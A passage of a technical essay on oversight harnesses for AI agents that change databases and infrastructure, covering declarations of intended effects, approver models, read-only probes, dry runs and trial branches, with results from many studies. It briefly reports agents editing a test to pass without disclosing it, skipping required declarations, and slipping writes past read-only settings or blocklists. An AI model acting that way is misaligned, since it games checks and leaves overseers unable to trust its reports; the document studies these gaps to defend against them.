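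For recurring operations, the application's business rules can produce the declaration instead of the agent. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes how developers use the tool's inputs and the company's policy to write a specification for cancelling retail orders, which the acting model can't change while it works. For order ORD-7281, the rules select the undelivered phone case, exclude the delivered phone, and base the refund on the case's price. They determine all of this before the agent acts, so a misreading by the agent can't affect it.

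Someone still has to foresee the operation and write the rule correctly. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, note that enforcing an agreement cannot correct errors in its terms. They suggest using reviewed templates for common operations such as payments and bookings.

The user knows best what the request meant, but can hardly be expected to list 38 order numbers. A more realistic approach is to have the agent draft the declaration and the user approve it, or a second model if the user doesn't want to read every draft.

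Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested the version with a second model. A strong model planned, and a smaller one, which could not see the environment, approved. They used 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage, many of them ambiguous about which objects the user meant. In a second round, they explained one confusing term in each request. The table gives the number of runs, out of 96, that changed something without authorization and the number that finished the job safely:

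| Arrangement | Unauthorized / safe, original requests | Unauthorized / safe, clarified requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 15 / 9 | 14 / 21 |
| Strong model writes a declaration that nobody reads | 10 / 7 | not tested |
| Approver sees only the command | 10 / 10 | 25 / 32 |
| Approver sees the command and its stated goal | 2 / 7 | 18 / 19 |
| Approver writes the command from the declaration | 10 / 12 | 29 / 35 |

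On the original requests, showing the approver the stated goal cut unauthorized changes from 10 to 2, partly because the agents changed something in 9 runs instead of 20. On the clarified requests, the difference between these two arrangements was too small to be clear. The unread declaration did not clearly help either, and the model often left it out. The required marker appeared in only 14 of the 30 runs that changed anything, so an instruction in the prompt is not enough, and the harness has to reject calls that come without a declaration.

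In the last arrangement, the declarations for the clarified requests named all 181 objects that changed, yet 29 runs changed objects that the user hadn't meant. The planner had read phrases such as "my stale jobs" too broadly and declared the wrong jobs, and the approver couldn't look up whose jobs they were. Wang and colleagues tried telling the approver to decline when in doubt, but the number of unauthorized runs went from 29 to 30.

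An approver therefore needs its own read access to the information that determines which objects belong to the request. For the 38 orders, that means the QA team's list and the payments table. If only the user knows some of the necessary information, the user has to approve the list of objects.

Software can do some of the approval. Wang and colleagues require the planner to quote the user word for word, and their code checks the quotation against the user's real messages. In a separate test, they added an extra request to the planner's copy of the message, and the code rejected all 72 declarations that quoted the added words. A genuine quotation proves only that the user said the words, so the approver still has to judge whether those words cover the action.

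For the order task, the harness could fill in the environment and the "unchanged" line from the operator's settings, and the agent could draft the rest. Any edit after approval needs a new approval. Some parts of a request can't become testable fields. Li and colleagues keep ambiguous and subjective requirements as advice to the agent and enforce only those that software can reliably check. Under that rule, the declaration would bind the agent to "38 rows" and leave "tidy" as advice.

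### Refusing vague declarations

A declaration can be as uninformative as the vague postconditions that Hoare's rules allow. The table compares "some rows change" with a stricter limit and with the full declaration:

| What the command does | "Some rows change" | "At most 38 rows change" | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancels the 38 declared orders | pass | pass | pass |
| cancels only 37 of them | pass | pass | halt |
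| cancels 38 other orders | pass | pass | halt |
| cancels 5,210 orders | pass | halt | halt |

Language models often write conditions that are true but too weak. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked models to write postconditions for 420 Python and Java routines. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original routine satisfied it in every test, and as complete if it also rejected every deliberately broken version they tried. GPT-5 wrote correct sets in 48% of attempts and complete sets in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets in 63% and complete sets in 21%. Newer models may do better. In a sample of 50 gaps, 78% came from weak conditions on the returned value and 16% from parts of an object that no condition covered. The equivalent mistakes in a declaration would be specifying new values too loosely and omitting an "unchanged" line.

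A schema, a set of rules for the form of the declaration, can refuse the worst cases before any probe runs:

```
kind         one of: insert, update, delete
target       a database and environment from the operator's list
count        a whole number; refuses "some", "about 40", "at most 38"
objects      existing identifiers, no wildcards, as many as the count
before       the old value of every column that changes, plus preconditions
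after        the new value of every column that changes
unchanged    set by the harness; the agent cannot edit it
tolerance    only columns that the operator has approved
source       required; must not be the command's own filter unless marked
```

This version is for updates and deletions, since new rows have no identifiers yet. The rule that identifiers must exist resembles a proposal in *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) that database agents submit plans with typed arguments and "grounded identifiers".

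Every field has to be compulsory. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker that blocks any request that declares stronger side effects than the tool's contract allows. The check runs only if the request includes the side-effects field, so a request that omits the field passes. If "count" were optional in the schema above, an agent could avoid having its count checked by leaving it out.

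A schema can require the agent to give a number, but it can't check whether the declaration is strict enough. Bobadilla and colleagues' harness rejects reasons shorter than 20 characters. In the five runs where the agent cheated without disclosing it, the reasons were long enough but general or incomplete, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect", which doesn't mention that the agent was about to edit the test.

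Empty conditions may also be rarer than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) reports on 115 failures of a model that writes specifications in Dafny. Only 4 of the specifications were trivial, while 60 were too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example of a weak condition that looks plausible. A program had to pair up numbers that share no divisor greater than 1, but the model's condition required only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

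Concrete cases expose weak declarations better than rules about form do. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), ordinary test cases revealed postconditions from Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak, including one that also allowed results below −1. A harness could test a declaration in a similar way without touching the database. It would alter the declared outcome slightly, by dropping one order, adding another, changing a status or inserting a row in a different table. If an altered outcome still satisfied the declaration, the harness would return the declaration to the agent and identify that outcome.

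## How accurately language models predict effects

Most fields of a declaration are predictions, and the agent can get them wrong even when the command is right. What happens then depends on both:

| | The command does what the user wanted | The command does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration fits the real effects | the write goes through | the error passes |
| The declaration doesn't fit | false halt | the harness stops the error |

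If the agent cancels the right 38 orders but doesn't predict that the shop will also fill in a `cancelled_at` date for each, the harness halts a correct command. Every step carries this risk, so false halts add up over a long task. The harness can also miss an error, as when the agent misread RES132 as RES123 and its declaration accurately described the wrong command.

Better prediction mainly reduces false halts. It also helps an agent notice, before submitting a command, that it would do more than the user asked for. The experiments so far compare predicted effects with actual effects, so they don't show how often an agent makes the same mistake in both a command and its declaration.

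The first systems used predictions to choose an action. WebDreamer, a 2024 system for agents that browse the web, simulated candidate actions and evaluated the imagined outcomes before acting (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Choosing Before Acting*, 2026). Xie, Yang and colleagues, in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024), fine-tuned one language model to predict an action's preconditions and another to predict its effects, much like the action descriptions in STRIPS. More recent models predict what the agent will see next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this in seven domains, including tool calls and terminals. But a declaration is about the state of the system, which the agent sees only in part. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state without producing any informative output.

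*MongoBench* (2026) measures how well models predict which documents a query will match in MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of table rows. This task closely resembles filling in the "objects" field of a declaration. Models mispredicted 10 to 31% of the test items they had written themselves. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, a MongoDB filter for "status is not paid" also matches every document that has no status.

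### Predicting how a changed service responds

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a change to a program affects many later calls to it. Each of the 255 scenarios contains the source code of a small Python service, a record of 5 to 56 earlier calls with their responses, one change to the service, and 40 future calls whose exact responses the model must predict. The six services handle login tokens, a bank ledger, a shopping cart, a file system, reservations and rate limits (caps on how often a client may call). The change either alters one token of the code, such as a comparison operator, or overwrites stored data, such as a counter or the clock. Zhang got the correct answers by running the changed service.

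In one scenario, an edit makes the rate limiter reject requests of size 1:

```
                               without the edit      with the edit
call 8   size 1, client k2     accepted, count 1     rejected
call 9   size 3, client k2     accepted, count 4     accepted, count 3
```

The edited line doesn't reject call 9, whose count changes only because call 8 no longer contributes to it. A model that considers each call separately will therefore predict call 8 correctly but get call 9 wrong.

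The edit alters only six of the 40 responses in this scenario, and the changes across the whole test alter 2,476 of 10,200. A program that ignores the changes and replays the old service gets the other 7,724 right, so it scores 75.7% without predicting any altered response correctly. None of the four models scored higher than that on all calls, which is why Zhang's main score counts only the altered responses. Accuracy over all rows would be similarly misleading for declarations, because an agent that always declared "nothing changes" would be right about almost every row in the database while missing every row its action changed.

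Zhang varied what the model could see of the earlier future calls. It saw their correct responses, no responses, or its own predictions. The table gives the share of altered responses that each model predicted exactly:

| Model | Correct responses shown | No responses shown | Own predictions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2% | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 29.0% | 33.2% |
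| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The differences between models are mostly within the margin of error, and the scoring program couldn't read about one in seven of Claude's answers. The drop from the first column to the others is much larger. A response such as "count 3" gives the counter's value, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the whole history. Copying doesn't explain the advantage, since a program that repeated the latest visible response to the same call scored only 19.3% with the correct responses shown.

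When the models relied on their own predictions, they typically made their first mistake at the second or third call. Only DeepSeek got any scenarios completely right, three of the 255.

Models also predict changes that don't happen. For each scenario, Zhang built a companion scenario in which the change affects none of the responses. When shown the correct earlier responses, DeepSeek predicted an altered response in 21% of its readable predictions, and Kimi did so in 25%. Each of these errors would cause a false halt if an agent declared it as an expected effect. The opposite mistake was also common. When DeepSeek mispredicted an altered response, it gave the old response 34% of the time.

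Much stronger models than these four exist as of December 2026 and would probably score higher. Zhang ran three of the four with reasoning switched off or requested off. Turning reasoning on helped DeepSeek more when it already had good information about the current state. Its score rose from 62.3% to 81.1% on 233 of the scenarios when it was shown correct responses, but only from 24.6% to 34.5% when it wasn't.

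### Effects of rules the model can't see

In CTE-Bench, the model can read the service's code, but an agent working in a company's software usually can't. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without that access, using ServiceNow, a platform where companies manage equipment, support tickets and expenses. The test system had 55 active workflows that start automatically when certain data changes. One workflow lowers a user's security clearance when the user has more than three pieces of equipment. Another then takes away any equipment for which the clearance is now too low. An agent that assigns a user one more laptop can trigger both workflows, but it sees only a success message.

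The models had to list the changes that tool calls would make, each as a table, a column, an old value and a new value. This is almost the form of a declaration. The score divides the number of correct entries by the number of different entries in the predicted and true lists together:

```
true changes        a, b, c, d
predicted changes   a, b, x
score               2 / 5 = 40%
```

GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. They predicted the complete list in only 5.4 to 8.6% of cases. They never did so for a single call, which Gupta and colleagues suggest was because the prompt gave no starting state.

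The scoring was strict and counted "0" instead of "False" as wrong, which a sensible tolerance would allow. Missing effects are a more serious problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude left out many changes, such as the entries that creating a support ticket adds to a table of metrics. One recorded update produced 88 changes in four tables. Newer models may know ServiceNow better, but they can't learn from general knowledge about a rule that a company wrote for itself last month. On such a system, an agent that predicted "nothing else changes" would halt after almost every correct command unless the operator first listed the routine side effects as tolerances.

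### Predicting what a change will break

An agent can learn some of these rules from experience. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict which components of a software system will break when one of them is changed. The standard method follows a graph of known dependencies and marks everything that depends on the changed component. It wrongly marks components that would tolerate the change and misses dependencies that aren't in the graph. In the paper's artificial systems, the missing dependencies accounted for 34.8% of the components that broke.

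The training data came from repeatedly restoring a system to the same saved state, making a different change each time, and recording what broke. A language model fine-tuned on these records had an F1 score of 0.571 on new artificial systems, against 0.431 for the graph method. F1 is high only if most predicted breakages are real and the model predicts most of the real ones. The trained model did better than the graph method on dependencies missing from the graph and worse on those in it, so it makes sense to use both. With real software libraries, a small agent listed 28% of the affected components before training and 50% afterwards.

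Su and colleagues also prove a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose two systems have the same dependency graph, and the same change breaks the billing service in one but not in the other. A predictor that sees only the graph and the change must give the same answer for both. If the two systems are equally common, its best answer is a probability of 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4 each time. In general, for a component that breaks in a share p of the systems that look alike:

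```
lowest possible average squared error  =  p × (1 − p)
```

A larger model that sees the same information can't reduce its error below this level. The airline's agent has the same limit if it doesn't know whether the passenger has flown the first leg, but it could find out with a query.

Su and colleagues derived a rule for when such a check is worth its price. They sampled the model's prediction many times and took the share of samples that listed a component as its probability β of breaking. In their scoring, a broken component costs 0.25, a preventive fix 0.05 and a check 0.01. Checking first pays if it is cheaper on average than both alternatives, fixing without a check and doing nothing:

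```
0.01 + 0.05β  <  0.05       (fixing without a check)   ->   β < 80%
0.01 + 0.05β  <  0.25β      (doing nothing)            ->   β > 5%
```

In practice, checking only the uncertain components added little, raising the score from 0.757 for plans based on predictions alone to 0.764. Checking every component scored 0.826, and it still scored highest when a check cost twice as much. The model was presumably often confident about components it had misjudged, so low uncertainty is a poor reason to skip a cheap query.

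### Training a model to predict the result of its own calls

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) present DyMo (short for dynamics modelling), a method that trains a model both to write tool calls and to predict their results. They trained a small Cohere model on requests, calls and the results of those calls, then continued with reinforcement learning. In use, the trained model writes several candidate calls, predicts the result of each and submits the one it considers most likely to succeed, a procedure Guo and colleagues call self-verification sampling.

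After the first stage of training, the model correctly predicted whether a call would pass the test suite's check 93.6% of the time, although only 72.8% of its own calls passed. Judging a call was apparently easier than writing one, which is encouraging for any procedure that asks an agent to predict before acting. However, the model only had to predict pass or fail, and always giving the more common answer would have been right about 71% of the time.

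A model can correctly predict that a call will succeed without predicting which data will change. For example, a call that cancels the wrong order can still succeed. In CTE-Bench, models correctly predicted whether a call would succeed in 69 to 93% of cases, even in the settings where they got most of the altered responses wrong.

Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request if it was less than 92% confident that any of its candidate calls would pass. About 95% of the calls it submitted were correct, but with a single candidate it refused 24% of requests. Without the option to refuse, it got at most 16% wrong, so at least a third of the refused calls must have been correct. With 64 candidates, it refused 13% of requests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model judged many of its correct calls to be failures, which is the same problem as a false halt.

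### What an agent should predict

An agent should declare the expected effects of one write at a time. If the user wants it to cancel the 38 orders, return the goods to stock and then close the test accounts, it should declare the effects of the second step only after the harness has recorded the actual effects of the first. In CTE-Bench, the models did about twice as well when they could see what had happened so far. With a single declaration for all three steps, the agent would have to rely on its own predictions instead.

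The agent should also query the current state first, so that it doesn't have to guess facts such as identifiers. Gupta and colleagues tested a reverse version of their task, in which models had to work out the calls from the changes, and found that 73.5% of the errors in user identifiers came from giving a username instead of the internal ID. Copying the ID from a query result avoids this error. The prompt in *EvoBelief* (2026) has a field where the model can name a "critical unknown" next to its prediction. A declaration could have the same field, and the harness could refuse the write until a query has supplied the missing fact.

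Finally, the agent should prefer quantities that a query can settle to a free description of what will happen:

| Free simulation | Quantity that a query can settle |
|---|---|
| "The old test orders will be gone and the shop will keep working." | 38 named rows of `orders` change from "pending" to "cancelled" |
| "The customer will get the money back." | one new row in `refunds`, for 35, linked to ORD-7281 |

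Ordinary code can compare the entries on the right with the database, but a person or another model would have to judge the sentences on the left. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found a language model unreliable as a judge because it could give high scores to meaningless predictions.

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, found a similar advantage for observable quantities in small prediction models that weren't language models. The models had to pick safe actions in simulated systems with ten variables. On a scale from 0 (a perfect simulator) to 1 (assuming nothing changes), the rate of unsafe choices was 0.25 when the model predicted the observed variables directly and 0.68 when the same design used hidden variables it had learned.

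A model's confidence can help decide which predictions to check more closely. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model that predicts the output of machine learning programs was right more often when it was more confident. A harness could therefore run additional queries when confidence is low. It should still run the basic queries when confidence is high, given how much Su and colleagues gained by checking everything.

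## Testing the declaration with read-only probes

No single query can test the whole declaration for the order task, so the harness needs several kinds of probe:

| Kind of probe | Example for the order task | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | is there an order 20117? | the target is there | whether it is the right target |
| Identity check | who placed order 20117, and in which database? | the object fits its description | whether the command affects other objects too |
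| Count | how many orders does the filter select? | the size of the change | which orders make up the number |
| List of identifiers | which orders does the filter select? | extra and missing orders | side effects, such as those of triggers |
| Preview | what would the tool do with this command? | the changes that the tool works out | effects that the preview skips |
| Trial run | what happens on a copy of the database? | actual effects on the copy | differences between the copy and the real system |

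The lower rows show more of what the command would do, but these probes take longer and many systems don't support them.

RES123 and RES132, the two bookings the agent confused earlier, both exist, so an existence check would pass for either one. An identity check could distinguish them if the declaration also included the passenger's name as it appears in the user's request. The harness would look up RES123, find a different name and halt.

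*ClawsBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for office agents, leaves this check to the agent, which has written instructions to read an item and confirm that it matches before changing it. He and colleagues' system has a stricter rule that blocks an update to an order unless the agent has already fetched that order. But an agent can fetch an order and ignore what it contains, so the harness should make the comparison itself. Another rule in their system requires every `UPDATE` and `DELETE` to include a `WHERE` clause. This stops a command with no filter, but not one whose filter is missing a condition it needs.

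### Two wrong filters

Suppose the agent remembers to exclude paid orders but forgets the test-account condition. The harness counts what the filter selects:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM orders o
WHERE o.status = 'pending' AND o.created_at < '2026-09-06'
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments p WHERE p.order_id = o.id);

declared: 38      probe: 2,914      ->  halt
```

(The 5,210 orders in the earlier example included another 2,296 with a payment on record.) The agent halts before it has cancelled anything.

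It then proposes a new filter, which adds the condition that the account's email address contains "test". This one selects 38 orders, exactly as declared, so the count probe passes. Suppose the `is_test` flag is correct in this database. A probe that uses the flag instead of the email address finds six errors:

```
selected, but the account is a real customer's:
   20131   greatest.hits@...
   20209   m.testa@...
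   20342   contest.desk@...

not selected, but the account is a test account:
   20164   qa-bot-7@...
   20251   checkout-demo@...
   20318   robot4@...
```

The count missed this because the two kinds of error cancelled out. If W is the set of orders that the write would change and D the set that it should change, then

```
|W| - |D|   =   |W - D|  -  |D - W|
 38 -  38   =      3     -     3      =  0
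```

A count shows only whether wrongly included orders outnumber wrongly omitted ones, or the reverse. An exact tie becomes much more likely if an agent that has just halted tries one condition after another until its filter returns the required 38.

A probe that reuses the write's filter therefore checks how many objects the write would affect, but not whether they are the right ones. To check that, the harness can use the account flag, or compare the selected orders with the order numbers in the declaration if those numbers come from an independent source.

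### Probes that return wrong answers

A probe can test a declaration only if it returns correct data, and web APIs, the interfaces through which programs query online services, don't always do so. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven answered at least one such request with a normal-looking but wrong result. Ten ignored a misspelled filter name and returned the count for the whole collection, which in one case was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested with an oversized page request returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

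Of these, shortened lists are the most dangerous for a harness because they can leave out the customer orders the probe was meant to find. A count that is far too large usually causes a false halt. The harness should at least compare the length of each list with the total the service reports.

Dip and colleagues also test whether a service applies a filter at all. Their harness sends the query with one condition, with the opposite of that condition and without it. The first two counts must add up to the last. For old, unpaid orders, with and without the test-account condition, the sums would be:

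```
                       test     not test     all
filter works:            38  +    2,876   =  2,914
filter ignored:       2,914  +    2,914   ≠  2,914
```

In an SQL database, the sum check can fail even though the filter works. An account whose `is_test` field is NULL matches neither "test" nor "not test", so the harness has to count such accounts separately.

A simpler check changes the filter's value and looks for a change in the count. It exposed 26 of the 28 filter names that the public APIs had ignored. Neither check can expose every fault, because a wrong result may still add up.

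Warning the agent that a check had failed did little to prevent wrong answers. On test services with built-in faults, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without a check and in 70.1% with a warning. When the harness withheld the suspect count, the share fell to 1.7%. With the count withheld, the agent answered in most runs that it couldn't determine the count. The equivalent verdict for a declaration is "undetermined".

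### Previews

Some tools can preview a command's effects, so the harness doesn't have to work them out with separate queries. The preview shows only what the command would do, so the harness still has to compare it with the declaration.

Terraform, the infrastructure program from the DataTalks.Club incident, can preview changes with `terraform plan`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the real objects, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes that would make the two agree. With `-destroy`, it lists what `terraform destroy` would delete. A harness can read the list in a machine-readable format and match each entry to the declaration. If the declaration is that nothing will change, the harness only needs an option that makes the command return exit code 0 for "no changes" and 2 for "changes".

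The real run can differ from the plan if someone changes the infrastructure in between. The option `-refresh=false` makes planning faster by skipping the comparison with the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. An agent might well add this option to save time, so the harness should write the plan command itself. The plan also lists only the objects that Terraform manages, so at DataTalks.Club it would probably have left out the automated snapshots that Amazon deleted along with the database.

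In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, the server itself can rehearse a write. The harness adds a parameter to the request:

```
POST /api/v1/namespaces/test/pods?dryRun=All
```

In a server-side dry run, the Kubernetes server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, and applies the operator's own rules, which may alter or reject the request. It does everything except save the result, and it returns the object it would have saved. A dry run on the user's own machine is a much weaker test. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of names that only the server validates, so a local dry run would accept an invalid one.

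Even the server's dry run has gaps. The server generates new identifiers and timestamps for each request, so any comparison with the real run must allow these to differ. Some of the operator's rules run in outside services called webhooks. Kubernetes refuses the dry run if a webhook could cause side effects, but it relies on the webhook's author to declare this correctly. The dry run also ends before other programs would react to the saved change. For instance, it doesn't run the separate controllers that may clean up related resources when someone deletes an object.

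If the request ends in `?dryRun` instead of `?dryRun=All`, the server allows side effects, and this preview can become a real write. The harness should therefore build the request itself and accept only `?dryRun=All`.

Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, accept the switch `-WhatIf`, which prints each intended operation and its target without carrying it out. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette uses it to preview deleting everything in a folder, and the output lists three files, including `importantfile.txt`. If an agent had declared two deletions, this preview would show the mismatch before any file was deleted.

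But `-WhatIf` works only where the author of a command has built it in correctly. A script's own functions and PowerShell's built-in commands usually inherit the switch from the function that calls them. However, a function in one script module doesn't inherit it from a function in another, so it may delete the files during what the user believes is a preview. Most modules that people write or download are script modules, and Marquette advises assuming that the switch won't carry over unless a test has shown that it does. For an agent's harness, this means allowing `-WhatIf` only for commands that the operator has tested.

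### Trial runs on a copy

Previews often leave out triggers and other automatic reactions. A trial run includes them, because the harness really executes the command, only on a copy. Copying a large database for every write would be slow, so some databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a separate version of the database that can change independently but shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database for agents that runs in a web browser, creates one with a single command. A trial of the order task could look like this:

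```
CREATE BRANCH trial;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE ... ;

changes on the branch:
   orders   38 rows   pending -> cancelled
   stock    52 rows   quantity increased
```

The harness then drops the branch, leaving the original unchanged. The second line of changes comes from a trigger that returns the ordered goods to stock. This change contradicts the declaration that nothing else in `shop` changes, and neither a count nor a list of orders would have revealed it.

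Agents already use database branches and rollbacks heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches and rolled back changes 50 times as often as people did. But current databases aren't ideal for this. According to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), systems tend to be fast at either creating branches or reading from them, but not both.

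A trial run shows only the effects that the copy can reproduce. If the copy isn't connected to the email service, the trial won't show that each cancellation sends an email to the buyer, but if it is connected, the trial may send 38 real emails. The operator should replace such connections with dummies that record what the command tried to send, so that the harness can compare these messages with the declaration too.

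If nobody can copy the system, a simulation may help. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent try out a sequence of tool calls on simulated tools, resetting the simulation after each failed attempt, before the agent uses the real ones. The agent is also instructed to check any simulated values again with real calls. This is sensible because a simulated shop has no record of which real customers have paid. A simulation can expose a badly planned sequence of calls, but the harness shouldn't accept simulated results as evidence for a declaration.

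### Deriving probes from the command

A harness can derive some probes without any declaration, because the text of a command reveals part of what it relies on. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a checker of this kind for coding agents. It parses each proposed command, along with any Python script that the command would run, and extracts predicates, which are the command's preconditions. It then tests each predicate by reading files, folders and program definitions:

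```
python reproduce.py    (in the folder /repo)
     /repo exists                      true
     /repo/reproduce.py exists         false   ->  warn

script containing "from dvc import DVC"
     a package called dvc exists       true
     dvc defines the name DVC          false   ->  warn
```

The predicates depend on the operation. A command that reads a file needs the file to exist, but one that creates a file needs only the parent folder to exist.

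To find out how common such false assumptions are, Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes bugs in Python projects. They confirmed 9,595 false assumptions among 120,801 calls. Of the failed runs, 46.6% contained at least one, compared with 32.3% of the successful runs. More than 85% of the false assumptions concerned either files and folders or Python packages and names, which a program can look up directly. The recordings come from a dataset published in 2024, so current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes.

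For the main test, people labelled 2,508 actions from the failed runs of four agent systems and found a false assumption in 1,401 of them. The table compares the checker with two alternatives. Precision is the share of warnings that were justified.

| Method | Bad actions flagged, of 1,401 | Good actions flagged, of 1,107 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 0.940 | 0.817 |
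| Same predicates, without looking at the workspace | 1,371 | 995 | 0.579 | 0.728 |
| Best of three language models as judges | 749 | 330 | 0.694 | 0.604 |

The method in the middle row flags any action from which it can extract a predicate. That includes nearly every action, so it catches most of the bad ones. Querying the workspace removed 931 of its 995 false alarms. The language models had only a description of the workspace and could not query it, and even the best of them missed almost half of the bad actions.

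Of the checker's 390 misses, 288 occurred because it had failed to extract the relevant code, command details or file contents. Only 13 came from the step that queries the workspace. The main difficulty was working out which facts to look up. A declaration helps with this because the agent has to name the conditions it relies on, including those that the command's text doesn't reveal.

Precision stayed high in live use. Across 385 bug-fixing tasks, the checker issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed immediately when they ran. Recall, the share of bad actions that the checker catches, fell from 72% in the main test to 53% on bad actions from successful runs, mostly because these involved temporary files and other facts that arise only while a program is running.

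Two features of this checker are unsuited to risky writes. First, it allows an action when a query can't determine whether a predicate is true. This is reasonable for a script that may not exist, since the worst likely result is an error message, but a harness about to cancel orders should record the verdict "undetermined" and hold back the write. Second, the checker looks only for commands that can't work as intended. It would pass the cancellation with the email filter, because the tables and columns it refers to all exist.

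### Commands and edits that go wrong silently

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a simpler checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. A fifth of the commands were valid examples from a human-maintained collection. The rest were altered versions with a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an invented option. The checker tested whether the shell could parse the command, whether the program was installed and whether its help text listed each option. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

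| Check | Invalid commands caught | False alarms, of 1,986 valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and installed program | all with these two faults | 0 |
| Options in the help text | 91.6% of those with an invented option | 198 |

All the false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi reduced them to 7.0% by having the checker return no verdict on options written in one ambiguous way, and it still caught as large a share of invalid commands. A harness could similarly block a command when an exact check fails and only warn when the reference may be incomplete.

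The 95.8% is probably too high. Althoubi wanted the benchmark to be independent of the checker, since otherwise it would only measure the checker's agreement with itself. But Althoubi confirmed that the altered commands were invalid using the same shell parser and program lookup that the checker uses, which guaranteed a perfect score on the two faults those tools detect. The false-alarm rate is better evidence because it comes from commands that people wrote.

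The experiment with code edits is more relevant to declarations, because some of the wrong edits caused no error at all. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, fixed the correct result of each in advance, and then disturbed the files, for example by inserting a line above the place to edit. This imitates a file that has changed since the agent read it. The outcome depended on how the edit identified its target:

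```
edit by line number:   "replace lines 40 to 52"
      the lines have moved down by one   ->   wrong lines replaced, no error

edit by exact text:    "replace this passage with that one"
      the passage is still there         ->   correct edit
      the passage has changed            ->   no edit, and an error message
```

After the text shifted by one line, no line-number edit was correct, and 99.1% of the files were silently corrupted. Exact-text edits never changed the wrong place as long as the program refused any passage that occurred more than once, but 2.0% did when it took the first match. Exact-text edits often failed, and succeeded in only 17.6% of trials once indentation changes were included, but a failed edit leaves the file intact and the agent can read it again.

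Names can be as unreliable as line numbers. Edits that selected a function by name and replaced all of it hit a different function in 12.7% of cases, even in undisturbed files, because two functions had the same name. Similarly, a calendar agent that deletes "the third event on Friday" will delete the wrong one if a colleague has just added an earlier meeting that day. The declaration should therefore describe each object by its identifier and some of its contents, so that a probe fails when the two no longer match.

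Althoubi says such checks establish only whether an action can take effect as written. An edit that replaces the right passage with faulty code would pass every time.

### Ensuring that a probe only reads

Queries can have side effects. Some mail services mark a message as read when an agent opens it, and `terraform plan` normally holds a lock while it runs, which can keep colleagues from making changes. So the harness can't assume a query is read-only because of its name or because the agent says it is.

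The strongest protection is a database account that has no permission to write. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of agent systems, recommends such an account for PostgreSQL, which rules out `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. *SQL Query Engine* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries, instead puts the connection into read-only mode, so the database rejects any write that the model generates. It makes sense to combine them:

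```
set up once:     CREATE ROLE probe LOGIN;
                 GRANT SELECT ON orders, accounts, payments TO probe;

for each probe:  BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
                 SELECT ... ;
                 ROLLBACK;
```

Read-only mode and an account without write permission each close a gap in the other. A program can usually switch its connection out of read-only mode, but it can't give its account new permissions. An account without write permission may still be able to call a stored function that writes with the function owner's permissions, but read-only mode blocks that write.

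A read-only restriction also protects only the resources it covers. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined a reviewing agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The agent's read-only setting protected files, but the agent could still change a database through a connection that was already open.

Restricting the queries adds another layer of protection. *AgentNLQ* (2026), which also translates questions into SQL, blocks nine kinds of statement, including `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DROP`. An agent can easily get around such a blocklist by accident. For example, `SELECT cancel_order(20117)` contains none of the nine, but it changes an order if `cancel_order` is a function that writes. An allowlist is safer because it blocks everything the operator hasn't approved.

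*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) shows how to enforce an allowlist in code, for the related purpose of keeping one customer's agent out of another customer's data. Its database module accepts only query objects from an approved builder and raises an error if given plain SQL text. A builder for probes could offer a few operations, such as looking up an order by number or listing an account's orders. However, code that bypasses the module has all the permissions of the underlying database account, so an allowlist doesn't replace a restricted database account.

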